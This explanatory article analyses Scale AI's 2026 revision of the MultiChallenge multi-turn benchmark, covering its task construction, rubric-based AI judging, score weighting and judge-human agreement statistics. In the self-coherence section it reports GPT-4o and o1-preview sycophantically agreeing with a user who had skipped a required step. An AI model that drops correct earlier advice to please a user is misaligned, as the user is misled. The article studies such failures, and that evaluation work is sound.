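# Scale AI's 2026 update of the MultiChallenge conversation benchmark

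## What MultiChallenge tests and how an answer is scored

In February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the grader of its MultiChallenge benchmark and revised 54 test items. It then re-ranked the newest models. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) presented the result as a more reliable test.

MultiChallenge is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule for comparing models. It tests conversations of several turns, where a good reply depends on something that came up earlier. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *MultiChallenge* because older multi-turn tests had become too easy. The leading models of the time scored close to the maximum on MT-Bench, a widely used test. Multi-IF, a newer alternative, concentrated on format instructions that a program can check,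 such as writing everything in capitals.

Each task in the benchmark is a conversation history that ends with a user message, which the model under test has to answer. The original release had 273 tasks, with an average of about five turns and 1,232 words per conversation. In the worked examples, a turn is one user message and the reply to it. These conversations are short for current models, and their length does not seem to explain their difficulty, since Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend when they plotted performance against the number of turns.

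### The four categories

Scale sorts the tasks into four categories, which it also calls axes. In instruction retention (69 tasks), the user sets a rule in the first message, says explicitly that it holds for the whole conversation, and never contradicts it later. In the paper's example, a film festival organiser rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, chats for a while about family films, and then asks for historical films that show diverse cultures and periods. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because one film on its list, *Shakespeare in Love*, is rated 15. Llama 3.1 405B recommended *Gladiator* and wrongly said it is rated 12 in the UK.

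Inference memory (113 tasks) tests whether a model uses a detail the user gave earlier when the last message depends on it but does not mention it. In one example, a man planning a dinner in Chicago says at the end of his fourth message that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Four messages later, he asks for a surprise dessert and its ingredients. The task writers avoided asking about such details directly because the test is whether the model recognizes their relevance unprompted.

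The third category, reliable versioned editing (41 tasks), covers the common case where a user revises a document with an assistant and then wants an earlier version back. The example is a schedule for a one-day workshop for pediatricians. The user adds a keynote speech, then adds a hands-on session, then moves the end of the day from 5 PM to 4 PM and lengthens lunch, and then makes two more changes. In the last message, the user mentions a sponsor who needs an hour and asks the model to return to the plan "we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". That is the third version, which has a one-hour lunch. Five of the six models Scale tried produced a 90-minute lunch, which comes from later versions.

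Self-coherence (50 tasks) tests whether a model stands by what the assistant has already told the user. It targets sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says. In one example, the assistant had told a user to connect her e-reader to wi-fi, then register it, then download a book. She said she was connected and asked whether all that was left was to choose a book. GPT-4o and o1-preview agreed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly told her to register the device first.

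### How Scale made the tasks

Trained annotators took 154 minutes per task when they wrote the conversations from scratch and 74 minutes when they started from a machine-written draft, so Scale had language models write the drafts.

A language model fills each of the drafting system's three roles. The planner receives a topic, a persona from a public collection, and a description of the category with examples of past failures, and writes a blueprint for a conversation meant to make an assistant fail. In one published blueprint, a travel blogger mourns a restaurant in Marseille, asks for a reminder to write about it, talks about other things, and then asks to change the reminder without repeating any of its details. The user agent turns the blueprint into messages. The responder, which the system picks at random from six leading models of 2024, answers as an ordinary assistant would.

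As the conversation goes on, the planner checks whether the responder has failed. If it has, the system saves the conversation. If it hasn't, the planner revises the blueprint and makes the challenge harder. The system discards the conversation if the responder reaches the turn limit without failing. The planner's instructions forbid it from gaslighting the responder or counting a technicality as a failure.

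Human annotators then edited or discarded each draft. They checked that it fitted its category, that it read like a real conversation, and that the models failed for a fair reason. The finished texts were on average 74.5 percent similar to the drafts. They then went through two layers of review by reviewers from a separate pool.

Scale also required that at least three of six models fail a task before accepting it: o1-preview, GPT-4o (August 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. The same six models served as responders. Judging by the printed verdicts and reasons, exactly three models failed in three of the four worked examples. The e-reader task, for instance, qualified because GPT-4o, Mistral Large and o1-preview failed it.

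Under this rule, at least three of the six models fail each task, so their average score can be at most 50 percent. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues stress that every frontier model scored below 50 percent, but that is not good evidence that the tasks were hard, because it results partly from the rule. An individual model could still have scored above 50 percent. The six models averaged about 23 percent, calculated from the published percentages, which is far enough below the limit to show that the tasks were hard for them.

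The rule also biases comparisons between the six models and all others. Suppose two models are equally good, but only the first is one of the six. Each of the first model's failures helped a task get into the benchmark, and some tasks it would have passed were left out. The second model's results had no effect on which tasks were selected. Unless the two models tend to fail the same tasks, the second will score higher on the benchmark.

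Sirdeshmukh and colleagues concede that the benchmark is "inevitably biased" against the six. They note that the open-weight models they tested later (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The bias can't explain that gap, because it works against those two models. They also say that comparisons between future models from the same six families and existing open-weight models would remain fair. This may be right, but they didn't test it, and a successor could well share some of its predecessor's weaknesses. The bias against the six themselves doesn't affect the leaderboard published after the update, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, which lists none of them.

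### One reply to a fixed transcript

The model under test writes one message per task. Everything before it, including the assistant's side of the conversation, is part of the task and the same for every model.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a later Scale benchmark for spoken conversation, uses the same format and explains why. If a model answered every turn itself, its first reply might differ slightly from the scripted one. The user's prewritten next message might then no longer make sense, and the question used to decide whether the final answer passes might not either. A fixed transcript prevents this and makes results easy to reproduce.

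The categories test something different from what their names suggest. In the e-reader task, the numbered steps came from whichever model was the responder, plus any changes an annotator made, so a model that takes the test today has to be coherent with statements it didn't make. Similarly, Gupta and Siegel describe versioned editing as a model editing "previous versions of its own responses", but the model being tested rarely wrote those versions.

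MultiChallenge's fixed transcripts also cannot show what happens when a model's own early mistakes pile up, because the tested model writes none of the earlier turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this by taking complete instructions, such as a school problem about how long it takes to make 60 snowballs when some of them melt, and cutting each into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, and the tested model replied every time. Average performance fell from 90 percent, when the models got the whole instruction at once, to 65 percent. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then stick to it. However, each model went through a somewhat different conversation, and the simulated user and other automatic parts sometimes made errors (in under 5 percent of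 the conversations Laban and Hayashi inspected).

A MultiChallenge score measures how well a model reads a conversation and responds to it, not how well it conducts one from the start.

### From an answer to a verdict

Most tasks have no single correct answer that a program could look for, and paying people to grade every new model's answers would be expensive, so Scale uses a language model as the judge. To help the judge, human annotators wrote a yes-or-no rubric question for each task as the last step in producing it.

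The rubric question for the nut allergy is "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" (The wording fits a shortened version of the conversation, in which the user asks for recipes.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the full transcript, suggested a goat cheese cashew caramel gelato from a Chicago shop and listed cashews among the ingredients. The judge receives only this answer and the rubric question, so it has no information about the girlfriend or her allergy. It only has to detect the cashews, and it replies "yes", so the answer fails.

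Sirdeshmukh and colleagues write that a "yes" means the answer has passed, but in their own example a "yes" has to mean it failed. Either the example is loosely worded or the scoring needs a record of whether "yes" or "no" counts as a pass for each task.

The judge doesn't see the conversation because, when Scale showed it everything and asked whether the answer met the category's criteria, it agreed with human raters only 36 percent of the time, against about 94 percent with rubric questions. This is probably because models that fail most of these tasks themselves are poor at grading them from scratch. With a rubric question, a person works out once what the conversation demands, and the judge only has to check the answer against the question, though this sometimes requires outside knowledge, such as the UK rating of *Shakespeare in Love* on the film task.

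Because of this arrangement, a task is usable only if a current model can answer its rubric question, and Scale has kept back harder tasks that do not meet this condition. Errors outside the question also don't affect the score. In the workshop example, o1-preview passed because it had restored the one-hour lunch, which was the only thing the failure criterion mentioned. But the user had also asked it to keep every planned session and detail, and it had dropped the half-hour of registration and coffee at 8:30.

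The paper's appendix prints human verdicts beside the full answers, and some of the verdicts look wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a fruit galette with pistachio paste and passed because it "did not include nuts in the suggested dessert". GPT-4o also passed, although the explanation printed beneath describes a failure for suggesting a pecan pie, which does not appear in the printed answer. In the e-reader task, the written criterion requires the model to point out two missing steps, choosing a language and registering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned only registering and passed. Humans gave these verdicts, so they are not evidence about the automatic judge's accuracy. They do suggest that some criteria and human labels were flawed, which is the kind of problem the revision of 54 tasks was meant to address.

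Gosai and colleagues later replaced the single question with multiple yes-or-no criteria, partly to get more reliable verdicts from the judge. Their spoken benchmark has 1,712 criteria for 452 conversations, an average of nearly four each, and an answer must satisfy all of its criteria to pass.

### From verdicts to a score

In the paper, a model's score is the plain average of its pass rates in the four categories. The table shows the human-graded results for the two best models at the time and how many points a single task moves the score.

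| Category | Tasks | Weight of one task (points) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 0.36 | 58.57 | 34.29 |
| Inference memory | 113 | 0.22 | 37.29 | 41.53 |
| Reliable versioned editing | 41 | 0.61 | 24.39 | 39.02 |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 0.50 | 45.45 | 34.09 |
| Score | 273 | | 41.42 | 37.23 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score is the average of its four category scores, (58.57 + 37.29 + 24.39 + 45.45) / 4, or 41.4. Each category makes up a quarter of the score regardless of how many tasks it has, so a task in a category of *n* tasks is worth 100 / (4 × *n*) points. Each of the 41 editing tasks is worth 0.61 points and each of the 113 memory tasks is worth 0.22, so one editing task counts almost as much as three memory tasks.

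For the six original models the choice of average makes little difference. Counting all tasks equally would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.1 instead of 41.4, and the order of the six would stay the same. It can matter elsewhere. In the paper's automatic grading, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 16.9 and Llama 3.1 405B, more than a hundred times its size, scored 16.5. The small model owed its lead to the editing tasks, where it passed 15 of 41 and the large one passed 4. With equal weight for every task the order reverses, to 14.3 against 16.5. (The large model was also one of the six, so the selection rule had already worked against it.)

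The percentages for the six original models correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if there were 118 memory, 70 instruction, 41 editing and 44 self-coherence tasks. This split also adds up to 273, but it differs from the one Scale published. Presumably Scale moved or replaced a few tasks between the human grading and the release. The weights in the table use the published split. They would change only slightly under the other split, except that a self-coherence task would count for 0.57 points.

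Scale has not published enough to show whether the current leaderboard averages scores in the same way. Scale Labs explains how it turns scores into ranks but gives no formula for the score. Gupta and Siegel report 81.96 for Gemini 3 Pro on inference memory and 57.50 as the best result on versioned editing, but they don't give all four numbers for any model, so a reader cannot check the calculation. I would not assume that the old rule still applies merely because nobody announced a change.

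Gosai and colleagues count all tasks equally in the spoken benchmark and describe their method as in line with MultiChallenge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores 54.65 overall on that benchmark, while the average of its four category scores would be 53.35. That 1.3-point difference would be enough to reorder models with close scores.

The scores that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published on 29 January 2025 are now a historical record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview led, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20.0, Llama 3.1 405B with 14.9, Mistral Large with 14.6 and GPT-4o with 12.5. The paper's text gives the top three scores as 38.3, 34.6 and 19.1, which do not match its own table. The text also gives June 2024 as the date of the winning Claude model, while the paper's appendix and the conference version, *MultiChallenge* (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025), give October 2024. On the current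 Scale Labs list, which uses the new judge and the revised tasks, GPT 6.1 Sol leads with 81.95.

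## What changed in 2026: a new judge and 54 revised tasks

On 3 February 2026, Scale Labs recorded the new judge and the revision of 54 tasks in a two-line note on the MultiChallenge leaderboard page. It explained the reasons for the changes almost seven weeks later, in a post by Gupta and Siegel on 23 March. The post's three top scores had already appeared on a version of the leaderboard last updated on 3 February.

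Gupta and Siegel announce that Scale reviewed every task, revised 54 of them, replaced the judge, and ran the latest models again. The re-run was necessary because scores from different judges and different sets of questions can't be compared fairly.

In the original paper, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Gupta and Siegel don't name the model that Gemini replaced, so it's unclear whether it was still GPT-4o. They credit the new judge with raising judge–human agreement by more than 5 percentage points. They describe the revised tasks in only a paragraph and two bullet points, though the revisions may have affected the scores as much as the new judge.

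### What Scale revised

The first kind of revision was to tighten rubric questions. The nut allergy question shows why some needed it. It contradicts Scale's rule that "yes" means a pass, and it doesn't specify whether coconut counts as a nut or how to judge a recipe that is safe except for optional almonds. Scale has not said whether this question was among the 54. Its leaderboard page still shows the old wording, right after the rule it contradicts.

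Gupta and Siegel describe the second kind as "removing edge cases where multiple responses could plausibly be judged correct". Most MultiChallenge tasks have many correct answers by design (a request for a dessert without nuts, for example), so this presumably refers to tasks where the user's request has two reasonable readings and the rubric question accepts only one.

Scale did not publish both the old and new versions of any task, so this example is invented. A user asks an assistant for a packing list, then asks it to shorten the list, then to add camping gear, and finally says "go back to the earlier list". That could mean the shortened list or the original one. If the rubric question accepts only the original, a model that restores the shortened list fails despite making a reasonable choice. A reviewer could fix the task by changing the user's message to "go back to the very first list",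 or by accepting either list.

"Removing" might also mean that Scale deleted some tasks. Gupta and Siegel mention 54 revised tasks but no deletions, so the benchmark probably still has 273 tasks, though they don't give the current total.

On the leaderboard page, Scale Labs describes the same work differently, as an update to the questions "for clearer axis alignment and improved judge accuracy on 54 tasks". Presumably, a well-aligned question should test the skill that its category, or axis, is about. The film festival task belongs to instruction retention, but it tested Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of film ratings as much as its memory for instructions. The model had evidently kept the rule in view but gave the wrong age rating for *Gladiator*. A better-aligned task might use a rule that needs no outside knowledge, such as a limit on the number of suggestions.

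The two accounts also leave it unclear what Scale edited. The leaderboard note mentions only evaluation questions, but Gupta and Siegel list ambiguous "task wording" among the problems, which suggests that some conversations may have changed too. If only the questions changed, Scale could have regraded a model's saved answers and seen which verdicts were different. But if the user's messages changed, the models had to write new answers, and some would have differed from the old ones even without the edits, because models rarely answer the same way twice.

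### What the revisions could do to scores

The 54 revised tasks make up 19.8 percent of the original 273. If every task counts equally, a model that passes six more of the 54 and loses no passes gains 2.2 percentage points, roughly the gap between first and second place in the March post.

Under the original paper's equal weighting of categories, the effect of the revisions depends on how the 54 tasks are split among the categories, which Scale hasn't published. If all 54 were inference memory tasks, they would account for about 12 of the 100 points. If they included all 41 versioned editing tasks and 13 self-coherence tasks, they would account for 31.5 points.

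Making a question more precise can raise or lower the pass rate. The table shows the verdicts on ten invented answers under the real nut allergy question and two invented revisions. One revision states that coconut is not a nut. The other also counts nuts in a suggested topping, even if they are not part of the recipe. The verdicts under the original question assume a judge that treats coconut as a nut and looks only at the recipes.

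| Ten invented answers | Original question | Coconut allowed | Toppings count | Both revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 without any nuts | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 with coconut and no other nuts | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 2 with almonds only as a suggested topping | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 with cashews in the recipe | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Pass rate | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

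After both revisions, the pass rate is unchanged, but four of the ten verdicts are different. The revisions raise the score of a model that tends to suggest coconut and lower the score of one that tends to suggest almond toppings. So even if the average stayed the same, the ranking could have changed.

### Whether the difficulty stayed the same

Gupta and Siegel write that the changes "do not alter the fundamental difficulty of the benchmark", but they give no figures to support this. The claim is plausible if "fundamental" refers to what a model has to do, since rewording a rubric question doesn't make it easier to account for an allergy mentioned four messages earlier. However, anyone comparing a 2025 score with a 2026 score also needs to know whether pass rates stayed the same.

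The second kind of revision may have raised them, because both repairs of the packing list make the task easier. One specifies which list the user wants, and the other accepts more answers. In versioned editing, this affects the skill being tested, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues designed the category to make models "resolve reference ambiguities". Reviewers therefore had to separate references that a careful reader can work out, like the one in the workshop task, from references that nobody can. If they clarified too many of the solvable ones, they removed some of the challenge.

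The rule that at least three of six models had to fail a task is another reason to expect the repairs to raise the average score. An unclear request makes a task more likely to qualify, because models that choose the "wrong" reading count as failures, while an overly generous pass criterion makes it less likely to qualify. The original set should therefore contain more faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The examples of unfair failures in the annotators' guidance and the two layers of review will have weakened this effect. It also applies less to the rubric questions, since annotators wrote those last.

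Some tasks had exactly three failures, the minimum to qualify. If revising one of these tasks turned a failure into a pass, the task would no longer meet Scale's condition for entry. Gupta and Siegel don't mention checking the revised tasks against that condition.

Tighter questions could have made the benchmark harder by catching answers that used to pass wrongly. On balance it probably became slightly easier, but this is inferred from how Scale built it, not measured. The 2025 paper's scores can't be used to check this because none of the models it scored appears on the current leaderboard.

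### What Scale left unpublished

The most useful missing figure is a set of scores for the same models under the old and new versions. With two changes at once, even that comparison would not show which one had moved a score. Separating them takes four gradings of the same answers:

| | Old questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | the benchmark before the update | effect of the revisions alone |
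| Gemini 2.5 Pro | effect of the new judge alone | the benchmark after the update |

This would take little work wherever the conversations are unchanged, because nobody has to run the tested models again. It would also show whether the two changes interact. A vague question may cause grading errors with a weak judge but not with a strong one, in which case the new judge would already have solved part of the problem the revisions were meant to solve.

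Gupta and Siegel also don't explain how the reviewers decided that a task was ambiguous. They don't say how many people reviewed each task, how often those people disagreed, or whether they read models' answers or only the task and its question. Reading the answers helps, because some faults only show up when a reasonable answer fails. But reviewers who know which model wrote a failed answer may be more likely to find fault with the task if they favour that model. In 2025, Scale guarded against this by having its human raters grade the six models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Gupta and Siegel don't say whether the 2026 reviewers followed the same rule, though nothing suggests that they favoured any model.

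It is also unclear whether the public copy of the benchmark has changed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues released the data and grading code in a GitHub repository, and the leaderboard page links to an open-source version. Gupta and Siegel don't mention an update to those files, and neither does the leaderboard note. A developer who downloads MultiChallenge and reports a score may be using the old questions, the old judge or both. Readers can compare that score with Scale's only if the developer names the judge and the version of the files.

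### How the revision compares with reviews of other benchmarks

Benchmarks normally contain faulty questions, but judging whether a fifth is a lot is harder than the best-known figures suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives "invalid question rates" for nine widely used benchmarks. The rates range from 2 percent for the mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to 42 percent for GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

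These numbers come from a chart whose axis is labelled "Precision@50". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data, defines this as the share of confirmed faults among the 50 questions that its method ranks as most suspicious, not among all the questions in a benchmark. The numbers look wrong even as precision, because any share of 50 questions is an even percentage and three of the nine values are 9, 23 and 31. They would make sense as counts, since 42 faulty questions out of 50 are 84 percent, the highest precision the paper reports. For GSM8K as a whole, the paper puts the share of invalid questions at about 5 percent, and the human labels used for its own test mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or 9 percent.

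Their method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, filled with ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones. They assume that a model's total score captures everything that can be learned from the test about its ability. This implies that the probability of model *i* answering question *j* correctly is σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, a stronger model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so success on one question should correlate with success on the others and with a high total score. Questions on which stronger models tend to do worse break this pattern, so an expert reviews them, sometimes after a language model has made a first pass.

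On GSM8K, this found faults much faster than simpler statistics did. But the rate of finding them dropped quickly after the first batch, and each of the three signals Truong and colleagues tried missed some invalid questions.

Scale could do the same with MultiChallenge, since it has verdicts for about thirty models on every task. But the method assumes that a test measures a single ability, which fits MultiChallenge badly because Scale chose the four categories to test different things. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a sound question can look faulty when a test measures several abilities. Running the analysis within each category would help, but would leave only 41 tasks for versioned editing. The method also can't detect a fault that affects every model alike, such as a rubric question so lenient that all models pass.

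A few faults in a benchmark can change rankings a lot when scores are close. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after a revision. Some faults are in the grading rather than the question. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "$5.00".

### The case of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, another of Scale's own benchmarks, is a closer comparison. It gives models programming tasks from real software projects and runs tests on the code they write. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional engineer went through every problem, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after giving up on an older one.

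Later that year OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent.

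OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, instructions that left out requirements nobody could have guessed, tests that checked so little that incomplete work passed, and misleading instructions. Scale has not published a similar breakdown for its 54 revised tasks. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted tasks it considered broken, while Scale counted tasks it revised, some of which may have needed only clearer wording.

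The audit's engineers looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, so no person checked the other 445, and any faults in them went uncounted. Tests that are too lenient are especially easy to miss, because nobody has a reason to investigate a pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines 100 randomly chosen tasks instead of flagged ones, and lenient tests were the most common fault among them. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

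OpenAI's own figures point to the same weakness. The best pass rate it cites is 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Reviewers of MultiChallenge who start from unfair failures will therefore mostly make the test easier. To find unearned passes, they would also need to check the answers that passed.

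On 22 September 2026 Scale Labs released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it described as cleaner and harder to game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the best result Scale Labs now lists on the full version, at 99.4 percent, and the top three models all score above 99. On a harder version they score between 92 and 98. Newer models account for part of the rise from 80.3 percent, but nobody can tell how much without old and new scores for the same model. If close to a third of the old tasks were broken, though, no model could plausibly have reached 99 percent on them, so some of the apparent difficulty probably came from bad tasks.

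## Experiments comparing the judge with human raters

A MultiChallenge score is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts, which are usually checked against human verdicts. Scale has published two such comparisons, an experiment with full tables in the original paper and a single sentence in the March 2026 post.

### The 2025 experiment

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues collected 1,638 answers by having the six original models answer every task. Human raters saw the six anonymous answers to each task together, and two layers of reviewers checked the raters' verdicts. GPT-4o then graded the answers twice, once with the rubric questions and once with the whole conversation and the category's criteria instead.

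GPT-4o agreed with the human raters on 93.95 percent of the answers when it judged with rubric questions, compared with 37.33 percent without them. The paper's text gives these figures as 93.91 and 36.01 percent. Agreement was also higher with rubric questions when Claude was the judge.

The judge agreed with the human raters 94 percent of the time, but agreement was easy because most of the answers were bad. The published pass rates imply that the raters passed 382 of the 1,638 answers, or 23 percent. A judge that failed every answer would therefore have agreed with them 77 percent of the time.

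Against that baseline, 37 percent agreement is very low, and even a coin toss would have given about 50 percent. Without a rubric question, GPT-4o was far too lenient. It disagreed with the raters on 63 percent of the answers, and only 23 percent were good, so at least 39 percent of all the answers must have been bad ones that it passed, which is more than half of the bad answers.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for such lopsided results:

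κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The published pass rates imply that GPT-4o passed 381 answers, also 23 percent. By chance, the judge and the raters would both pass about 5 percent of answers (0.23 × 0.23) and both fail about 59 percent (0.77 × 0.77). Pₑ is therefore about 0.64, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.83. The judge that marks every answer as a fail gets a kappa of 0.

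The table gives the published agreement for each category, along with the "always fail" baseline and kappa, both calculated from the paper's pass rates.

| Category | Agreement without rubric questions (%) | Agreement with rubric questions (%) | Always "fail" (%) | Kappa with rubric questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44.44 | 92.26 | 71 | 0.81 |
| Inference memory | 37.53 | 94.62 | 79 | 0.84 |
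| Reliable versioned editing | 31.82 | 94.85 | 81 | 0.83 |
| Self-coherence | 31.05 | 94.12 | 75 | 0.85 |
| Overall | 37.33 | 93.95 | 77 | 0.83 |

Versioned editing has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because it has the most failures. The kappas differ only slightly, and rubric questions worked in all four categories.

The experiment may still have been easier for the judge than its later work. Annotators wrote each rubric question last, when they had probably seen how the six models failed the task, so they could word the question to catch those mistakes. A newer model may fail in a way the question doesn't cover, or succeed in a way it accidentally rules out. The 2025 result therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will agree with human raters as often on the 2026 answers.

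### How judge errors change a score

GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on 93.95 percent of the answers and disagreed on about 99. Since they passed almost the same number of answers, the disagreements must have split almost evenly into about 49 false passes (answers that only GPT-4o passed) and 50 false fails (answers that only the raters passed).

These errors cancelled out in the total but not for individual models. GPT-4o's grading put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.3 points higher than the human grading did and o1-preview 1.5 points lower, so Claude's lead grew from 4.2 points to 7.0. The order of the six models stayed the same. But in the March 2026 post the top three models are within 2.5 points of each other, so a shift of almost 3 points could easily reorder them.

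A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. For GPT-4o in 2025, the totals above imply a sensitivity of about 87 percent (332 of 382) and a specificity of about 96 percent (1,207 of 1,256).

If *p* is the share of answers that are really good, the judge's passes come from two places, the good answers it recognises and the bad ones it lets through:

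observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for diagnostic tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In a made-up example, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

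| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Bad answers | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 645 | 355 | 1,000 |

The leaderboard would show 64.5. Putting that into the formula gives (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.595 / 0.85 = 0.70, the true share.

The same judge would score a weak model too high. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were good, it would pass 90 of them and 45 of the bad ones, and the model would score 13.5 instead of 10. A weaker model gives the judge more bad answers to pass by mistake and fewer good ones to fail. With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when a third of the answers are good.

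GPT-4o's errors cancelled out in 2025 because its balance point, 23 percent, was also the average pass rate of the six models. They wouldn't cancel out today. If GPT-4o kept the same error rates, a model that deserved 65 would score about 58, and a perfect model about 87. These scores are inferred, because nobody has published GPT-4o's error rates on newer answers, but they show why false fails matter more as models improve. The room above today's top score of 81.95 depends on the current judge's sensitivity, which Scale hasn't published.

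The correction uses human verdicts to estimate the two rates, so it is imprecise when few answers have human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent that passes 30 percent of a very large set of answers. Narrowing the 95 percent interval around the corrected score to less than 10 points takes about 200 answers with human labels.

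It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. If two models should both score 65, but the judge recognises 90 percent of one model's good answers and 85 percent of the other's, their scores will differ by more than 3 points, and applying the same correction to both won't remove the difference.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger differences in the grading of exam questions. It measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one small model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In another case, correcting two models' results with the same sensitivity and specificity put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Scale's rubric questions are probably easier to grade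 than these exam answers, so the differences should be smaller. Checking whether they are small enough would require human labels for several models' answers.

### Newer tests of judges

Three later experiments, two of them independent of Scale, compare AI judges with human raters on similar tasks. None tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge.

For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Of the instructions, 202 involve several turns and 22 come from MultiChallenge. Each instruction has a checklist of constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone. If the source benchmark supplied evaluation scripts, those scripts checked the answers. Otherwise, two annotators judged every answer against every constraint. The judge model received the instruction, any earlier conversation, the answer and the checklist, and replied yes or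 no for each constraint.

The answers followed 74.6 percent of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as followed would be right about three-quarters of the time without finding a single violation. Wen and colleagues therefore report a separate F1 score for each verdict. For "violated", F1 combines the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right and the share of real violations it finds into a number between 0 and 1.

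On multi-turn conversations, Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.912 for followed constraints and 0.688 for violated ones. A separate group of human raters scored 0.927 and 0.710 on the same task. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.891 for followed constraints, close to Gemini, but only 0.495 for violated ones.

Part of the gap in F1 between the two verdicts arises because the same error rates produce a lower F1 for the rarer verdict. "Pass" was the rarer verdict in MultiChallenge's 2025 experiment, but "fail" is rarer at the top of today's leaderboard, as it is in *IF-RewardBench*. A judge could therefore now agree with human raters on most of the best models' answers and still miss many of their failures.

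The results also support Scale's use of rubric questions. Wen and colleagues had judges rank several answers to the same instruction, once by checking each constraint on a checklist and once by comparing whole answers without it. They then measured how well each ranking correlated with the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For multi-turn conversations, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.599 with the checklist and 0.460 without it. For single instructions, the checklist didn't help it (0.561 with, 0.589 without). Judges seem to need guidance on what to look for most in conversations, which fits the drop to 37 percent in Scale's own experiment.

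Judges also did better on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style or playing a role in a given situation. A question such as "Does the recipe contain nuts?" is closer to the first group. Some other findings are less relevant to Scale's judge. For example, Wen and colleagues report that stronger models' answers are harder to judge, but they measured this with rankings, and answers of similar quality are naturally hard to rank.

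In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) used the labels "yes", "partial" and "no". Human annotators labelled 653 constraints on 141 answers from a small model, and found 555 satisfied, 33 partly satisfied and 65 violated. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore be right 85.0 percent of the time. Eight of the eleven set-ups tested scored below that, and the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8 percent.

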